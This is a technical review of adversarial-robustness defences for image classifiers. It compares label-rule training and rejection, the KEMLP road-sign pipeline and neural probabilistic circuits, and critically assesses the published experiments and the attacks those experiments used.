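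Hidden auxiliary labels are easier to keep secret, and an attacker can't deliberately adjust a label without knowing it exists. Rules from a specialised field, such as which defects can occur together in a manufactured part, would probably also be harder to guess than the fact that a bicycle is a vehicle. But the flip-only attacks and APGD-CE sometimes produced consistent errors without using any rules, and keeping the rules secret does not prevent those errors.

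## How much robustness training and rejection add in tests

The central experiment on label rules comes from Melacci and colleagues, who tested training with rules and rejection both separately and together.

### Datasets and networks

The tests used the ANIMALS, CIFAR-100 and PASCAL-Part datasets. ANIMALS contains photographs of seven species from ImageNet, a large public image collection. PASCAL-Part has twenty kinds of object as main labels and 44 parts, such as *wheel* and *beak*, as auxiliary labels. Its images can show several objects, whereas each image in the other two datasets has exactly one main label.

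In all three datasets, only 30% of the training images had labels. On ANIMALS and PASCAL-Part, the researchers also removed most of the labels from those images.

| Dataset | Labels (main) | Share removed from labelled images | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | 33 (7) | 90% | 5,808 | 1,243 |
| CIFAR-100 | 120 (100) | 0% | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| PASCAL-Part | 64 (20) | 70% | 7,072 | 1,515 |

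All the networks started from ResNet50, a widely used image network already trained on ImageNet. In the "last-layer" networks, only a new last layer was trained on the dataset, while in the "fine-tuned" networks the last convolutional layer was trained on it too. Because ANIMALS also comes from ImageNet, ResNet50 may already have been trained on some of its test photographs. That would help explain why even the networks without rules label nearly 99% of the test photographs correctly.

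### Accuracy on clean images

The next table gives the clean scores on the main labels, in percent. The score is accuracy for ANIMALS and CIFAR-100, and F1 for PASCAL-Part. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the network finds. "Heavier rules" means a larger weight λ on the constraint loss: 1 instead of 0.01 on ANIMALS, 10 instead of 3 on CIFAR-100, and 1 instead of 0.1 on PASCAL-Part.

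| Dataset | Last layer, no rules | Last layer, rules | Last layer, heavier rules | Fine-tuned, no rules | Fine-tuned, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.3 | 55.6 | 52.8 | 60.5 | 61.6 |
| PASCAL-Part | 73.8 | 75.9 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.0 |

At the weights chosen by cross-validation, the rules improve every score, by 0.4 to 4.6 points. Weighting the rules more heavily makes the predictions more consistent but not more accurate. On PASCAL-Part, the constraint loss of the last-layer networks is 2.73 without rules, 1.74 at the cross-validated weight and 0.74 at the heavier weight. In the same order, their losses are 1.44, 1.04 and 0.73 on CIFAR-100, and 0.58, 0.21 and 0.20 on ANIMALS. On PASCAL-Part, moving from the cross-validated weight to the heavier one lowers their F1 by 6.4 points.

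### What training adds

Melacci and colleagues attacked the ANIMALS and CIFAR-100 networks with their own MKA and with four attacks from AutoAttack, a standard collection. Earlier sections described two of the four, APGD-CE and Square. The other two are APGD-T, which works like APGD-CE but targets nine wrong classes in turn, and FAB-T, which searches for the nearest image that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class.

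The table shows the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks under white-box attack, without any rejection.

| Attack | ANIMALS, no rules | ANIMALS, rules | CIFAR-100, no rules | CIFAR-100, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKA | 25.6 | 31.7 | 29.0 | 31.4 |
| APGD-CE | 21.9 | 51.1 | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| APGD-T | 12.9 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| FAB-T | 20.0 | 29.5 | 26.7 | 30.6 |
| Square | 96.3 | 97.7 | 57.2 | 60.1 |

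Training with the rules helps against every attack, but the one large gain, 29 points under APGD-CE on ANIMALS, is misleading. The gain under APGD-T is only 5 points. With the same limit on the perturbation, the network classified at least 33% of the test images correctly under APGD-CE but not under APGD-T. The network was not robust on those images, because perturbations that fooled it existed and APGD-CE failed to find them. APGD-CE may have missed them because the rules made the predictions more confident, which flattened the gradient that the attack follows.

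For a fairer comparison, the next table shows each network's lowest score under any of the five attacks, for both kinds of attacker. Refusals again count as correct on perturbed images and as errors on clean ones. The last row of each group shows Neural Rejection, a defence that uses no label rules. Clean scores differ slightly from those in the earlier table, probably because the averages cover different training runs.

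| Network and defence | ANIMALS: clean | White-box | Black-box | CIFAR-100: clean | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Last layer:** none | 99.0 | 14.9 | 29.1 | 51.0 | 21.6 | 23.1 |
| Training with rules | 99.3 | 15.4 | 29.8 | 52.9 | 24.2 | 32.3 |
| Rejection | 91.8 | 43.3 | 53.7 | 48.1 | 26.9 | 27.6 |
| Training and rejection | 92.3 | 47.8 | 56.0 | 49.4 | 31.8 | 40.7 |
| Neural Rejection | 99.2 | 55.5 | 71.7 | 49.0 | 24.5 | 48.3 |
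| **Fine-tuned:** none | 98.6 | 12.9 | 47.2 | 59.4 | 26.0 | 48.4 |
| Training with rules | 99.1 | 18.0 | 57.5 | 60.0 | 28.3 | 51.6 |
| Rejection | 92.7 | 36.8 | 66.9 | 57.4 | 31.1 | 55.1 |
| Training and rejection | 93.2 | 60.7 | 82.2 | 56.7 | 37.6 | 59.5 |
| Neural Rejection | 98.6 | 37.3 | 79.2 | 59.7 | 30.4 | 54.2 |

Training with the rules adds between 0.5 and 5.1 points against white-box attackers and up to 10.3 points against black-box attackers, with the largest gain on the fine-tuned ANIMALS networks. For the last-layer CIFAR-100 networks, the heavier rule weight raised the lowest score against black-box attackers from 32.3% to 35.5%, but made little difference against white-box attackers (24.2% and 24.7%).

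The black-box attacker knew the target's architecture and trained a substitute of the same kind on other data. If the target is a last-layer network, the substitute shares every layer with it except the last. This probably explains why black-box attacks on ANIMALS do much more damage to last-layer networks than to fine-tuned ones.

### What rejection adds

On ANIMALS, rejection contributes much more than training. For the fine-tuned networks, rejection raises the lowest white-box score from 12.9% to 36.8% when the network has not learned the rules, and from 18.0% to 60.7% when it has. Training and rejection together add 47.8 points, compared with 5.1 for training alone and 23.9 for rejection alone. Training with the rules cuts the constraint loss on clean images to about a quarter, so a threshold that rejects one clean image in ten can be much lower, which may explain why the two work so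 well together.

The drawback is that accuracy on clean images falls from 99.1% to 93.2%. Even without attacks, a user would have to deal with nearly 6 more failures per hundred images.

Rejection works best against attacks that stop just past the boundary between two classes. On the fine-tuned ANIMALS network trained with the rules, it raises accuracy from 18.0% to 97.3% under APGD-T and from 29.5% to 99.8% under FAB-T. The rule that exactly one main label holds could account for much of this. A confident error on a single species adds almost nothing to the constraint loss, but at a boundary two main labels have the same score s. If the other five are at zero, the rule's penalty is (1 − s(1 − s))², which is at least 0.56. Melacci and colleagues gave the rule a weight of 10, so it adds at least 5.6 to the loss, compared with an average total of 0.09 on clean images.

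Some of the detection may come from checking whether one species scores clearly higher than the others, which requires no knowledge about hooves or feathers. The biological rules also contribute, at least against black-box attackers, since the networks with rejection did worse when Melacci and colleagues removed some of those rules. Removing them had no clear effect against white-box attackers. No experiment tests the one-species rule on its own, so its share of the detection is unknown.

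### When Neural Rejection does better

Neural Rejection comes from earlier work by several of the same researchers. It replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier that compares an image's internal features with stored examples from the training set. The score for a class drops as the image moves away from its examples, and the system rejects the image if no class scores high enough. Like the rule-based test, it needs no attacked images for training, but it doesn't need the auxiliary labels that the rule-based test requires.

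With last-layer networks on ANIMALS, Neural Rejection clearly outperforms training and rejection with rules. Its lowest white-box score is 55.5%, compared with 47.8%, and its lowest black-box score is 71.7%, compared with 56.0%. It also does better against black-box attackers on the last-layer CIFAR-100 networks, with 48.3% compared with 40.7%. FAB-T is the only white-box attack on CIFAR-100 under which it scores higher, with 50.9% compared with 44.6% on the fine-tuned network.

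Among fine-tuned networks, those that use the rules for both training and rejection have a higher lowest score than those with Neural Rejection in all four comparisons. The largest lead is on ANIMALS under white-box attack, 60.7% against 37.3%. But the network with Neural Rejection was trained without the rules. With the rules used only for rejection, the score is 36.8%, slightly below Neural Rejection's 37.3%.

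The two defences also refuse different numbers of clean images. Refusing a clean image counts as an error, so Neural Rejection can have refused at most 0.8% of clean ANIMALS images with the last-layer network and 1.4% with the fine-tuned one. The developers set the rule-based test to refuse about 10% of validation images. This higher refusal rate helps the rules under attack, where every refusal counts as a success. On ANIMALS, the best rule-based system scores 60.7% under white-box attack and 93.2% on clean images, while the best Neural Rejection system scores 55.5% and 99.2%.

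The test may also have been easier for Neural Rejection than for the label rules. The MKA attack includes a term for avoiding rejection by the label rules, but Melacci and colleagues describe no corresponding term for keeping images close to Neural Rejection's stored examples.

### Why CIFAR-100 gains less

On CIFAR-100, training and rejection together raise the lowest white-box score of the fine-tuned networks by only 11.6 points, from 26.0% to 37.6%. According to Melacci and colleagues, the gain is small because a wrong class often appears together with its own superclass, so the answer is consistent with the label rules. Clean images also have a higher constraint loss than those in ANIMALS, so the developer has to set a higher rejection threshold.

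Under white-box MKA, every CIFAR-100 network would score higher by refusing a random tenth of all images than it does with the rule-based test. The fine-tuned network trained with the rules, for example, scores 31.4% without rejection and 37.6% with it, while random refusals would give 0.9 × 31.4 + 10 = 38.3%. On ANIMALS, the rules raise the corresponding network's score from 31.7% to 60.7%, while random refusals would raise it only to 38.5%.

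The test still does better than random refusal on clean CIFAR-100 images. It lowers accuracy from 60.0% to 56.7%, while random refusals would lower it to 54.0%. It also does better under APGD-CE, an attack that doesn't try to avoid rejection. For the fine-tuned network trained with the rules, robust accuracy under APGD-CE is 29.6% without rejection and 37.8% with it, compared with 36.6% for random refusals. But against an attacker who knows the rules, the test detects too few CIFAR-100 images to be of much use.

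### Why PASCAL-Part behaves differently

The PASCAL-Part rules are richer. Under one, a motorbike must have a visible wheel, headlight, handlebar or saddle, and under another, a handlebar must belong to a bicycle or a motorbike. Melacci and colleagues found that detection worked better on average than on CIFAR-100, but worked best in networks that had not learned the rules. They attribute this to small parts being hard to recognise. The networks predict parts that aren't there, and training with the rules then uses these false predictions to adjust the other labels.

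A clean picture can also get a high penalty if the network misses the object's parts. Suppose a network gives *motorbike* a score of 0.95 on a clean picture but scores each of the four parts at only 0.1. The penalty for the first rule is 0.95 × 0.9⁴ = 0.62, so the defence may reject a correct answer. If this happens often, the developer has to raise the threshold, and more attacked images pass.

PASCAL-Part is the only one of the three datasets in which an image can have more than one main label. The researchers tested it only with the MKA attack, because the AutoAttack methods are for single-label classifiers. The strongest evidence for this defence of multi-label classifiers therefore comes from the other two datasets, where each image has one main label.

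### How hard the attackers tried

MKA was the only one of the five attacks that used the label rules. As expected, it was the strongest white-box attack on networks with rejection on CIFAR-100. On ANIMALS, however, APGD-CE did more damage to four of the five networks with rule-based rejection, even though it ignored the rules. For example, the network fine-tuned without the rules scored 39.3% under MKA and 36.8% under APGD-CE, and the gap for one last-layer network was nearly 12 points.

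Melacci and colleagues attribute the strength of APGD-CE to better optimisation. APGD-CE adapts its step size, uses momentum and restarts five times from random points, while MKA runs 50 iterations of ordinary projected gradient descent. They did not test APGD-CE with the constraint loss added to its objective. Such an attack could well push accuracy below 60.7%.

The choice of settings may have weakened MKA further. The researchers tried several values of α, the weight of the constraint loss in the attack, and kept the one that minimised the attack's objective. But that objective includes α times the constraint loss, so a smaller α lowers it automatically. This criterion therefore favours attacks that give the rules little weight. A stricter test would select the α that left the fewest images either correctly labelled or rejected.

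Separate scores for each attack also make a network look more robust than it is, because a real attacker can try several methods on the same image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the work behind the leaderboard, uses AutoAttack cumulatively, so an image counts as correct only if it survives every attack. In one example, a network labels 46 of 50 images correctly. APGD-CE makes it mislabel 19 of those, and a second form of APGD makes it mislabel one of the remaining 27, which leaves a final score of 26 out of 50.

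For the best ANIMALS system, MKA succeeded on 39.3% of images, APGD-CE on 33.4%, APGD-T on 2.7%, and the other two attacks on 0.3% combined. The share of images that would survive all five attacks ranges from 24%, if each attack fooled different images, to 61%, if the weaker attacks succeeded only where MKA did. The published averages don't narrow this range.

### How small the perturbations were

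The attacks were limited to perturbations of size 0.5 on ANIMALS and 0.03 on CIFAR-100. Melacci and colleagues state that, for MKA, these are L2 bounds on pixel values between 0 and 1. They do not name the norm for the AutoAttack runs, but the results fit L2 much better than L∞. With an L∞ bound of 0.5, an attacker could turn any photograph plain grey, yet the Square attack left nearly all ANIMALS images correctly labelled. On CIFAR-100, an L∞ bound of 0.03 would be close to the customary 8/255 (0.0314), which reduces an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 0.0% accuracy, yet the undefended networks here still scored above 21%.

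An L2 bound of 0.03 allows only very small perturbations. The usual L2 bound for CIFAR-10 images, which are the same size, is 0.5, about 17 times larger. If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, a bound of 0.03 lets each value change by about 0.14 brightness steps. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so in such a file the attacker could change at most 58 values by one step each.

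The ANIMALS budget is also small. *Can Domain Knowledge Alleviate Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers?* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes the photographs as having several resolutions. If the researchers scaled them to 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ResNet50, a perturbation spread evenly over the image would change each pixel value by about a third of a 1/255 step. The customary ImageNet L∞ bound of 4/255 allows every value to change by four steps, which corresponds to an L2 norm of about 6.1.

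The researchers also plotted accuracy for other budgets, up to 1 on ANIMALS, 0.2 on CIFAR-100 and 2 on PASCAL-Part. Under white-box attack, training with the rules helped on CIFAR-100 only at small budgets, and large enough perturbations always went undetected. Results at 0.03 are therefore weak evidence of how the defence would perform at the usual 0.5.

### Where adversarial training stands

None of the networks in the experiment was adversarially trained. Adversarial training is still the usual benchmark for other defences, and Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, counts it among the most effective. The table gives the averages Bunzel calculated in July 2026 for the adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The last column compares their clean accuracy with that of ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design.

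| Images and bound | Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

The best models do much better than the averages. Bunzel lists a CIFAR-10 network with 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under attack. This is slightly above the top entry in RobustBench's April 2026 table, which has 73.71% under attack. The newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024.

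On CIFAR-100, adversarially trained networks can be roughly compared with the label rules despite the different norms. A perturbation with an L2 norm of at most 0.03 changes no colour value by more than 0.03, so a network that withstands everything within the L∞ bound of 8/255 (about 0.031) also withstands that perturbation. The leading CIFAR-100 network in the April 2026 table labels 42.66% of perturbed images correctly without refusing any. The best rule-based system reaches 37.6% against far smaller perturbations, and that figure includes its refusals.

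The comparison isn't entirely fair to the rules, because Melacci and colleagues had labels for only 30% of the training images and their method doesn't train on attacked images. But their best CIFAR-100 network also labelled only about 60% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.22% for the leading adversarially trained network and 80.75% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a common CIFAR design that Bunzel uses as a reference.

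A developer could also combine the two approaches. Wang tests a different defence this way, by adding a new last layer to adversarially trained networks. The layer classifies an image by the distance between its features and a typical example of each class, an idea related to Neural Rejection. Because the layer can block the gradients that attackers rely on, Wang also attacks several substitutes for the system, including the original classifier, and reports that robustness still improves. Label rules could be tested the same way.

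A brief search found no experiment that adds a constraint loss or rule-based rejection to adversarial training. *LogicNet* (2023), which predicts facial attributes, uses "adversarial training" to mean training with a second network that judges whether the predicted attributes are logically consistent. It does not train on perturbed images. In the closest tests, Ma and colleagues and Jeanneret and colleagues combined class hierarchies with adversarial training, but neither group rejected images with inconsistent labels.

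Melacci and colleagues plan to combine adversarial training with label rules so that inputs far from real images violate the rules more strongly. Ordinary adversarial training might have the opposite effect. It teaches a network to give a perturbed image of a cat the same labels as the original, and those labels satisfy the rules. The network would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be harder to detect if it learned to keep related labels together everywhere near each image.

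## Combining separate detectors through label rules

The networks that Melacci and colleagues tested predict all their labels from the same inner layers, so one perturbation can easily change related labels together. A developer can try to prevent this by training a separate detector for each piece of evidence and adding a reasoning stage. Gürel, Qi and colleagues built such a system for road signs, called KEMLP (*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, 2021).

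### How the pipeline weighs the evidence

KEMLP consists of a main model, which is an ordinary network that names the sign, and auxiliary detectors for the sign's shape and content. Two kinds of rule connect a detector to a class:

- A permissive rule says that the evidence is enough for the class. If a sign bears the word STOP, it is a stop sign.
- A preventive rule says that the class requires the evidence. If a sign is a stop sign, it is an octagon.

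Finding the word therefore counts in favour of "stop sign", while not finding it leaves the label undecided. Not finding an octagon counts against "stop sign", because a stop sign cannot be round, but finding one leaves the label undecided, because other objects can be octagonal.

A factor graph, which is a probability model with one factor for each rule, combines the answers. For the decision o, which is 1 for "stop sign" and 0 for anything else, the formula is

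P(o) = (1/Z) · exp(b + w · [o agrees with the main model] + Σ wᵢ · [permissive rule i holds] + Σ wⱼ · [preventive rule j holds])

Each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The number b depends on o and can reflect how common the class is, and Z makes the two probabilities add up to one. The system returns the more probable answer. A broken rule lowers an answer's probability without excluding it, so a rule with exceptions can still contribute if its weight is small.

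Suppose the weights are 1 for the main model, 2 for the word rule and 1.5 for the octagon rule, and b is zero. An attacker perturbs a speed-limit sign until the main model reads it as a stop sign, but the detectors find neither the word nor an octagon. The answer "stop sign" gets 1 for agreeing with the main model and 2 for satisfying the word rule, whose premise is false, but nothing for the octagon rule, which it breaks. Its total is 3. The answer "something else" contradicts the main model but satisfies both rules, so its total is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. The probability of a stop sign is e³ / (e³ + e^3.5) = 0.38, so the pipeline overrules the main model.

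In the opposite attack, the main model misses a real stop sign but the detectors find both the word and the octagon. The totals are 3.5 for "stop sign" and 2.5 for "something else", and the probability of a stop sign is 0.73.

With these weights, the pipeline always follows the majority of its three components, so an attacker who has fooled the main model needs to fool only one of the two detectors. If the word detector also fails on the real stop sign, the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.27.

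### How the pipeline learns its weights

The training program chooses the weights that make the true classes of the training images most probable, given the components' outputs for those images. On clean images the main model is almost always right, so the program would give it nearly all the weight and leave almost none for the detectors. To avoid this, Gürel and colleagues flip the main model's prediction at random in a fixed share of the training examples.

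The researchers tried eleven shares from 0 to 1 and reported the best results. The best share was 0.8 for most white-box tests, 0.4 for stickers on stop signs, and 0.2 for black-box attacks and natural corruptions. A developer has to choose one share without knowing which attack will come, but the researchers still report consistent gains across 46 attacks and corruptions with a share of 0.5 throughout.

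The random flips affect only the main model. The program therefore learns how much to rely on the detectors from their performance on clean images, which may be much better than their performance under attack.

### When more detectors help

Gürel and colleagues prove that the pipeline is more accurate than its main model if it has enough sufficiently good detectors. They measure accuracy as a weighted average over clean and attacked images, and describe each detector by a truth rate and a false rate. The word detector's truth rate is the share of stop signs on which it finds the word, and its false rate is the share of other signs on which it wrongly finds the word. The octagon detector is used to rule out stop signs, so its truth rate is the share of other signs on which it finds no octagon, and its false rate is the share of stop signs whose octagon it misses.

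The theorem assumes n permissive and n preventive detectors. The pipeline beats the main model if the detectors' truth rates exceed their false rates by a wide enough margin on both clean and attacked images. The required margin is smaller when n is larger, and wider when the main model is better.

Suppose half of all images are attacked, and the main model is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one. If each detector has a truth rate of 0.9 and a false rate of 0.1, the condition holds from seven detectors of each kind upwards. In this simple case, where all detectors are equally good, the pipeline's error rate is at most exp(−n(t − f)²), where t is the truth rate and f the false rate. That gives 1.1% for seven detectors of each kind and 53% for one. (The published exponent is twice as large, apparently because the proof counts n independent detectors where there are 2n.)

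In the road-sign experiments, each sign has only one rule of each kind (n = 1). In that case, even perfect detectors meet the theorem's condition only if the main model's average accuracy is below about 25%, and the main models were well above that. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the pipeline can still improve on these models, but the theorem does not explain the measured gains.

The proof also assumes that the components' errors are independent given the true class and whether the image is clean or attacked, so one component's error doesn't make another's more likely. If seven detectors vote and each is wrong on 20% of attacked images, the majority is wrong on only 3% when the errors are independent. If all seven fail on the same images, the majority is wrong on 20%, no better than a single detector.

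### The road-sign tests

Gürel and colleagues tested their method on 12 types of German road sign, using 3,888 images of 32 by 32 pixels. They chose common signs that look different from one another, because writing rules and building detectors for all 43 types in the dataset would have taken much more work. Their pipeline has 19 components: the main model, 14 detectors for types of border, three for contents such as an arrow, and a digit reader for the speed limits.

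GrabCut, a segmentation program that uses no neural network, separates the sign from its background. The border detectors then receive only the border pixels, and the content detectors only the outlines of what is on the sign. Gürel and colleagues trained the permissive detectors mainly to avoid false alarms and the preventive ones mainly to avoid misses.

The table shows accuracy in percent under L∞ attacks with up to 1,000 steps of PGD. For each main model, it compares the model alone with the whole pipeline. The black-box attacker used a substitute for the main model.

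| Main model | Clean | White-box, 8/255 | White-box, 32/255 | Black-box, 8/255 | Black-box, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, alone | 99.4 | 43.1 | 3.6 | 68.0 | 25.7 |
| Ordinary, in pipeline | 98.3 | 71.8 | 26.1 | 79.5 | 41.9 |
| Adversarially trained at 8/255, alone | 93.7 | 71.8 | 13.0 | 89.0 | 64.8 |
| Adversarially trained at 8/255, in pipeline | 96.8 | 81.6 | 30.6 | 90.2 | 65.9 |
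| Adversarially trained at 32/255, alone | 74.7 | 65.6 | 29.0 | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| Adversarially trained at 32/255, in pipeline | 91.5 | 83.2 | 41.9 | 81.7 | 66.8 |

The pipeline lowers an ordinary network's clean accuracy by about one point. But for the adversarially trained networks in the table, it restores much of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, up to 17 points. Label rules and adversarial training can therefore complement each other, at least in a pipeline with separate detectors.

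Against black-box attacks, the pipeline helps an adversarially trained network much less, and at 32/255 it sometimes worsens performance. The largest loss in the L∞ tests was 2.7 points, for a network trained at 16/255.

For the physical attack, the researchers took sticker designs from an earlier study and placed them digitally on 40 stop signs. The ordinary network recognised two (5%), and the pipeline recognised 35 (87.5%). Adversarially trained networks scored between 12.5% and 50% alone and 90% in the pipeline. The strongest alternative was a network trained against small rectangular patches, which scored 90% alone and 100% in the pipeline.

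They also tested perturbations that none of the networks had been trained against, which imitate fog, snow, JPEG compression, elastic distortion and a wavy texture called Gabor noise. At the stronger of two settings, the ordinary network scored 24% to 34% alone and 52% to 65% in the pipeline. A network adversarially trained at 8/255 clearly outperformed the ordinary one only against snow and Gabor noise.

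The pipeline's gains were more uneven on natural corruptions, which no attacker has optimised. It raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 57.6% to 72.4% on images with altered contrast, but only from 76.2% to 78.1% on foggy images.

A more recent paper on road signs, *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), trains a network on clean images to match written descriptions of each class, without separate detectors. It reports that, of the ten methods compared, only this one improved robustness against every attack on every dataset and network design.

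### What the attacker could target

The white-box attacker in these tests had full access to the main model and attacked only that model. Gürel and colleagues explain that some parts of the pipeline are not differentiable, so the usual attack cannot compute a gradient through the whole system. Attackers often replace such parts with a differentiable approximation or search without gradients, but Gürel and colleagues report neither kind of attack.

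At 8/255, the pipeline with an ordinary main model scores 71.8%, the same as a network adversarially trained at that size, and it is more accurate on clean images. But the comparison is uneven, because the attacker optimised against the whole adversarially trained network and only one of the pipeline's 19 components. The pipeline's results are therefore not full white-box results in NIST's sense.

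In one black-box test, the attacker trained a single substitute network on the whole pipeline's answers and attacked that network. Accuracy fell slightly further than with a substitute for the main model, to 76.2% at 8/255 for the pipeline with the ordinary network. However, the substitute probably learned little about the detectors, because the pipeline labels almost all clean images correctly and its answers are therefore nearly the same as the true labels.

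The black-box tests showed a similar pattern, which Gürel and colleagues take as a sign that the robustness does not come only from gradients that mislead the attacker. That is reasonable for the main model, but it cannot show how well the detectors would withstand an attack designed for them. Teso's warning about unprotected networks also applies, since KEMLP adds 18 of them.

### Whether the detectors fail together

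The results for the ordinary network suggest that even an attack on the main model alone harms the detectors. The pipeline's gain over the main model equals 55% of the main model's errors at 4/255, 50% at 8/255, 41% at 16/255 and 23% at 32/255. If the perturbation did not affect the detectors, this share should stay roughly constant.

The 17 yes-or-no detectors also use the same network design as the main model, and attacks often transfer between similar networks. The preprocessing should make transfer harder, because the detectors receive borders and outlines instead of the full image. But six of the twelve signs, including the stop sign, have a border that no other sign shares, and for these both rules rely on the border. The octagon is both sufficient and necessary for a stop sign, and KEMLP has no detector for the word STOP. An attacker who spoils the outline can therefore defeat both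 rules, contrary to the independence assumption.

An attacker can spoil a sign's outline without confusing a human driver. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used an image generator to alter a sign's appearance, and tested which features of a stop sign matter by leaving them out of the generator's instructions. Without the sign's text, only 19% of human judgements still identified a stop sign. The recognition systems depended more on shape and colour. Leaving out the shape raised the attack's success rate to 62%, and leaving out the colour raised it to 69%. A rule that checks for the word would therefore help against such attacks, but one that checks for the octagon could support the wrong answer.

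### Predicting the class from attributes alone

KEMLP uses a main network to classify the sign directly, then corrects that network's prediction. *Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) proposes a design without a main network. An attribute model first estimates probabilities for the sign's colour, shape, symbol and text. A probabilistic circuit, which is a network of sums and products, then gives the probability of each class for any combination of attributes. The circuit learns from labelled data how attributes relate to classes, so an expert does not have to write these relations as rules.

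For K attributes, the system adds up over all possible combinations a = (a₁, …, a_K):

P(class | image) = Σₐ P(a₁ | image) · … · P(a_K | image) · P(class | a)

In *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) prove that an attacker who perturbs the image cannot change the class probabilities by more than the total change in the attribute probabilities. They measure change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The circuit therefore cannot amplify an attack, and the system's robustness depends entirely on the attribute model.

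This theorem assumes only that multiplying the attribute probabilities is the right way to combine them for a given image. Unlike KEMLP's theorem, it does not require the attributes to fail independently under attack. But it gives no protection if the attribute model is weak. If an attacker lowers the probability of *red* from 0.95 to 0.05, the bound allows the class probabilities to change by as much as 0.9.

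### Correcting a wrong attribute

Summing over individual attribute combinations can fail when one attribute is wrong. Chen and Zhao give the example of a no-entry sign with the attributes red, circle and slash. If an attacker makes the attribute model predict blue instead of red, most of the probability moves to the combination of blue, circle and slash. Almost no training images have that combination, so the circuit may no longer favour "no entry", even though the other two attributes are still correct.

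The modified system, RNPC, assigns an unusual combination of attributes to the class with the closest typical combination. It uses the same trained networks and changes only the final calculation. If the typical combinations of every two classes differ in at least d attributes, the system tolerates up to r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ wrong attributes, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Error-correcting codes repair damaged messages on the same principle.

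In one of their test sets, for example, each image contains three handwritten digits, and the task is to add them. Only ten of the 1,000 possible combinations occur, among them 6-3-7 and 9-6-8, and any two of the ten differ in all three digits, so d is 3 and r is 1. If an attacker turns 6-3-7 into 9-3-7, the closest permitted combination is 6-3-7, and the system returns the correct sum, 16. If the attacker changes two digits to make 9-6-7, the closest is 9-6-8, and the system returns the wrong sum, 23.

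In the four-label example with cats and motorbikes, the label vector for a cat differs in only one label from the vector for an animal with no more specific label, so r is 0 and the method cannot correct any mistakes. Rules can repair a mistake only if the admissible vectors are far apart.

### How much the change helps

Chen and Zhao compared RNPC with the original design and with two concept bottleneck models, which also predict readable attributes first but derive the class from them differently, often with a simple linear layer. On all four datasets, every system had an accuracy of at least 98.5% on unperturbed images, and RNPC scored between 99.4% and 99.95%.

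The largest gains came on the handwritten digits, with five digits per image. When an attack changed one digit by up to 0.11 in L∞ (about 28 brightness steps), the original design's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. When the attacker targeted two digits, the most RNPC can correct on this dataset, RNPC was 37 points more accurate than the best other system. Its lead tended to shrink once the number of attacked digits exceeded r.

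On synthetic faces with eight attributes, RNPC did no better than the original design, because both were already highly robust. On road signs, the two also performed similarly, and their lead over the concept bottleneck models shrank as the perturbations grew.

The approach failed on the road signs because an attack on any one attribute also sharply reduced accuracy on the others, even though Chen and Zhao had trained a separate small network for each attribute. They suspect that the networks learned to rely on features that occur together. For example, every diamond-shaped sign in the dataset is white, so a network can use the shape to recognise the colour. These results matter for KEMLP because they show how the independence assumption can fail, although KEMLP's detectors see only parts of the sign.

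For adversarial training, Chen and Zhao attacked a randomly chosen attribute of each training image, so that the networks learned to recognise the other attributes without it. Afterwards, attacks spread much less, and both versions of the system outperformed the concept bottleneck models at every perturbation size.

The datasets also favour the method. Chen and Zhao chose the permitted digit and face combinations to be far apart, and sorted the road signs into four broad groups that differ in at least three attributes. In the full German dataset, some classes differ in only one attribute, so r is 0. The attackers aimed to make attributes wrong in any way they could. None of them pushed several attributes towards another class's typical combination, as an attacker who knew the correction method would try to do.

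A separate theorem compares the two versions when the attribute model adds random noise to limit the effect of small perturbations. It gives an upper bound on how far an attack can shift each system's answers, measured by total variation distance. For three digits, the bound for the original system is 500 times as large as the bound for RNPC. But at the noise level in the experiments, even the RNPC bound is about 3.5, and total variation distance never exceeds 1. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee at that noise level, and a formal certificate for a classifier with a reasoning stage needs a tighter bound.

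Stability against attacks does not make a system accurate. When Chen and Zhao set r to 5 for the images with five digits, every combination counted as close to every class. The system's answers no longer depended on the image, so no attack could change them, but only 29.9% were correct.

### Attributes as a new target

Other studies of concept bottleneck models find that the attributes give attackers a new target. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes attacks that remove or add an attribute without changing the predicted class. Such an attack could mislead a person who relies on the attributes to understand the prediction, or trigger a false alarm in a system that checks the attributes against rules.

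*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) finds that standard concept bottleneck models are highly vulnerable to attacks on their attributes, but that a training penalty for unstable attributes helps considerably while lowering accuracy only slightly. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) finds that the attribute stage made models more robust to geometric perturbations but more vulnerable to attacks on the attributes. This trade-off may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether the stage helps.

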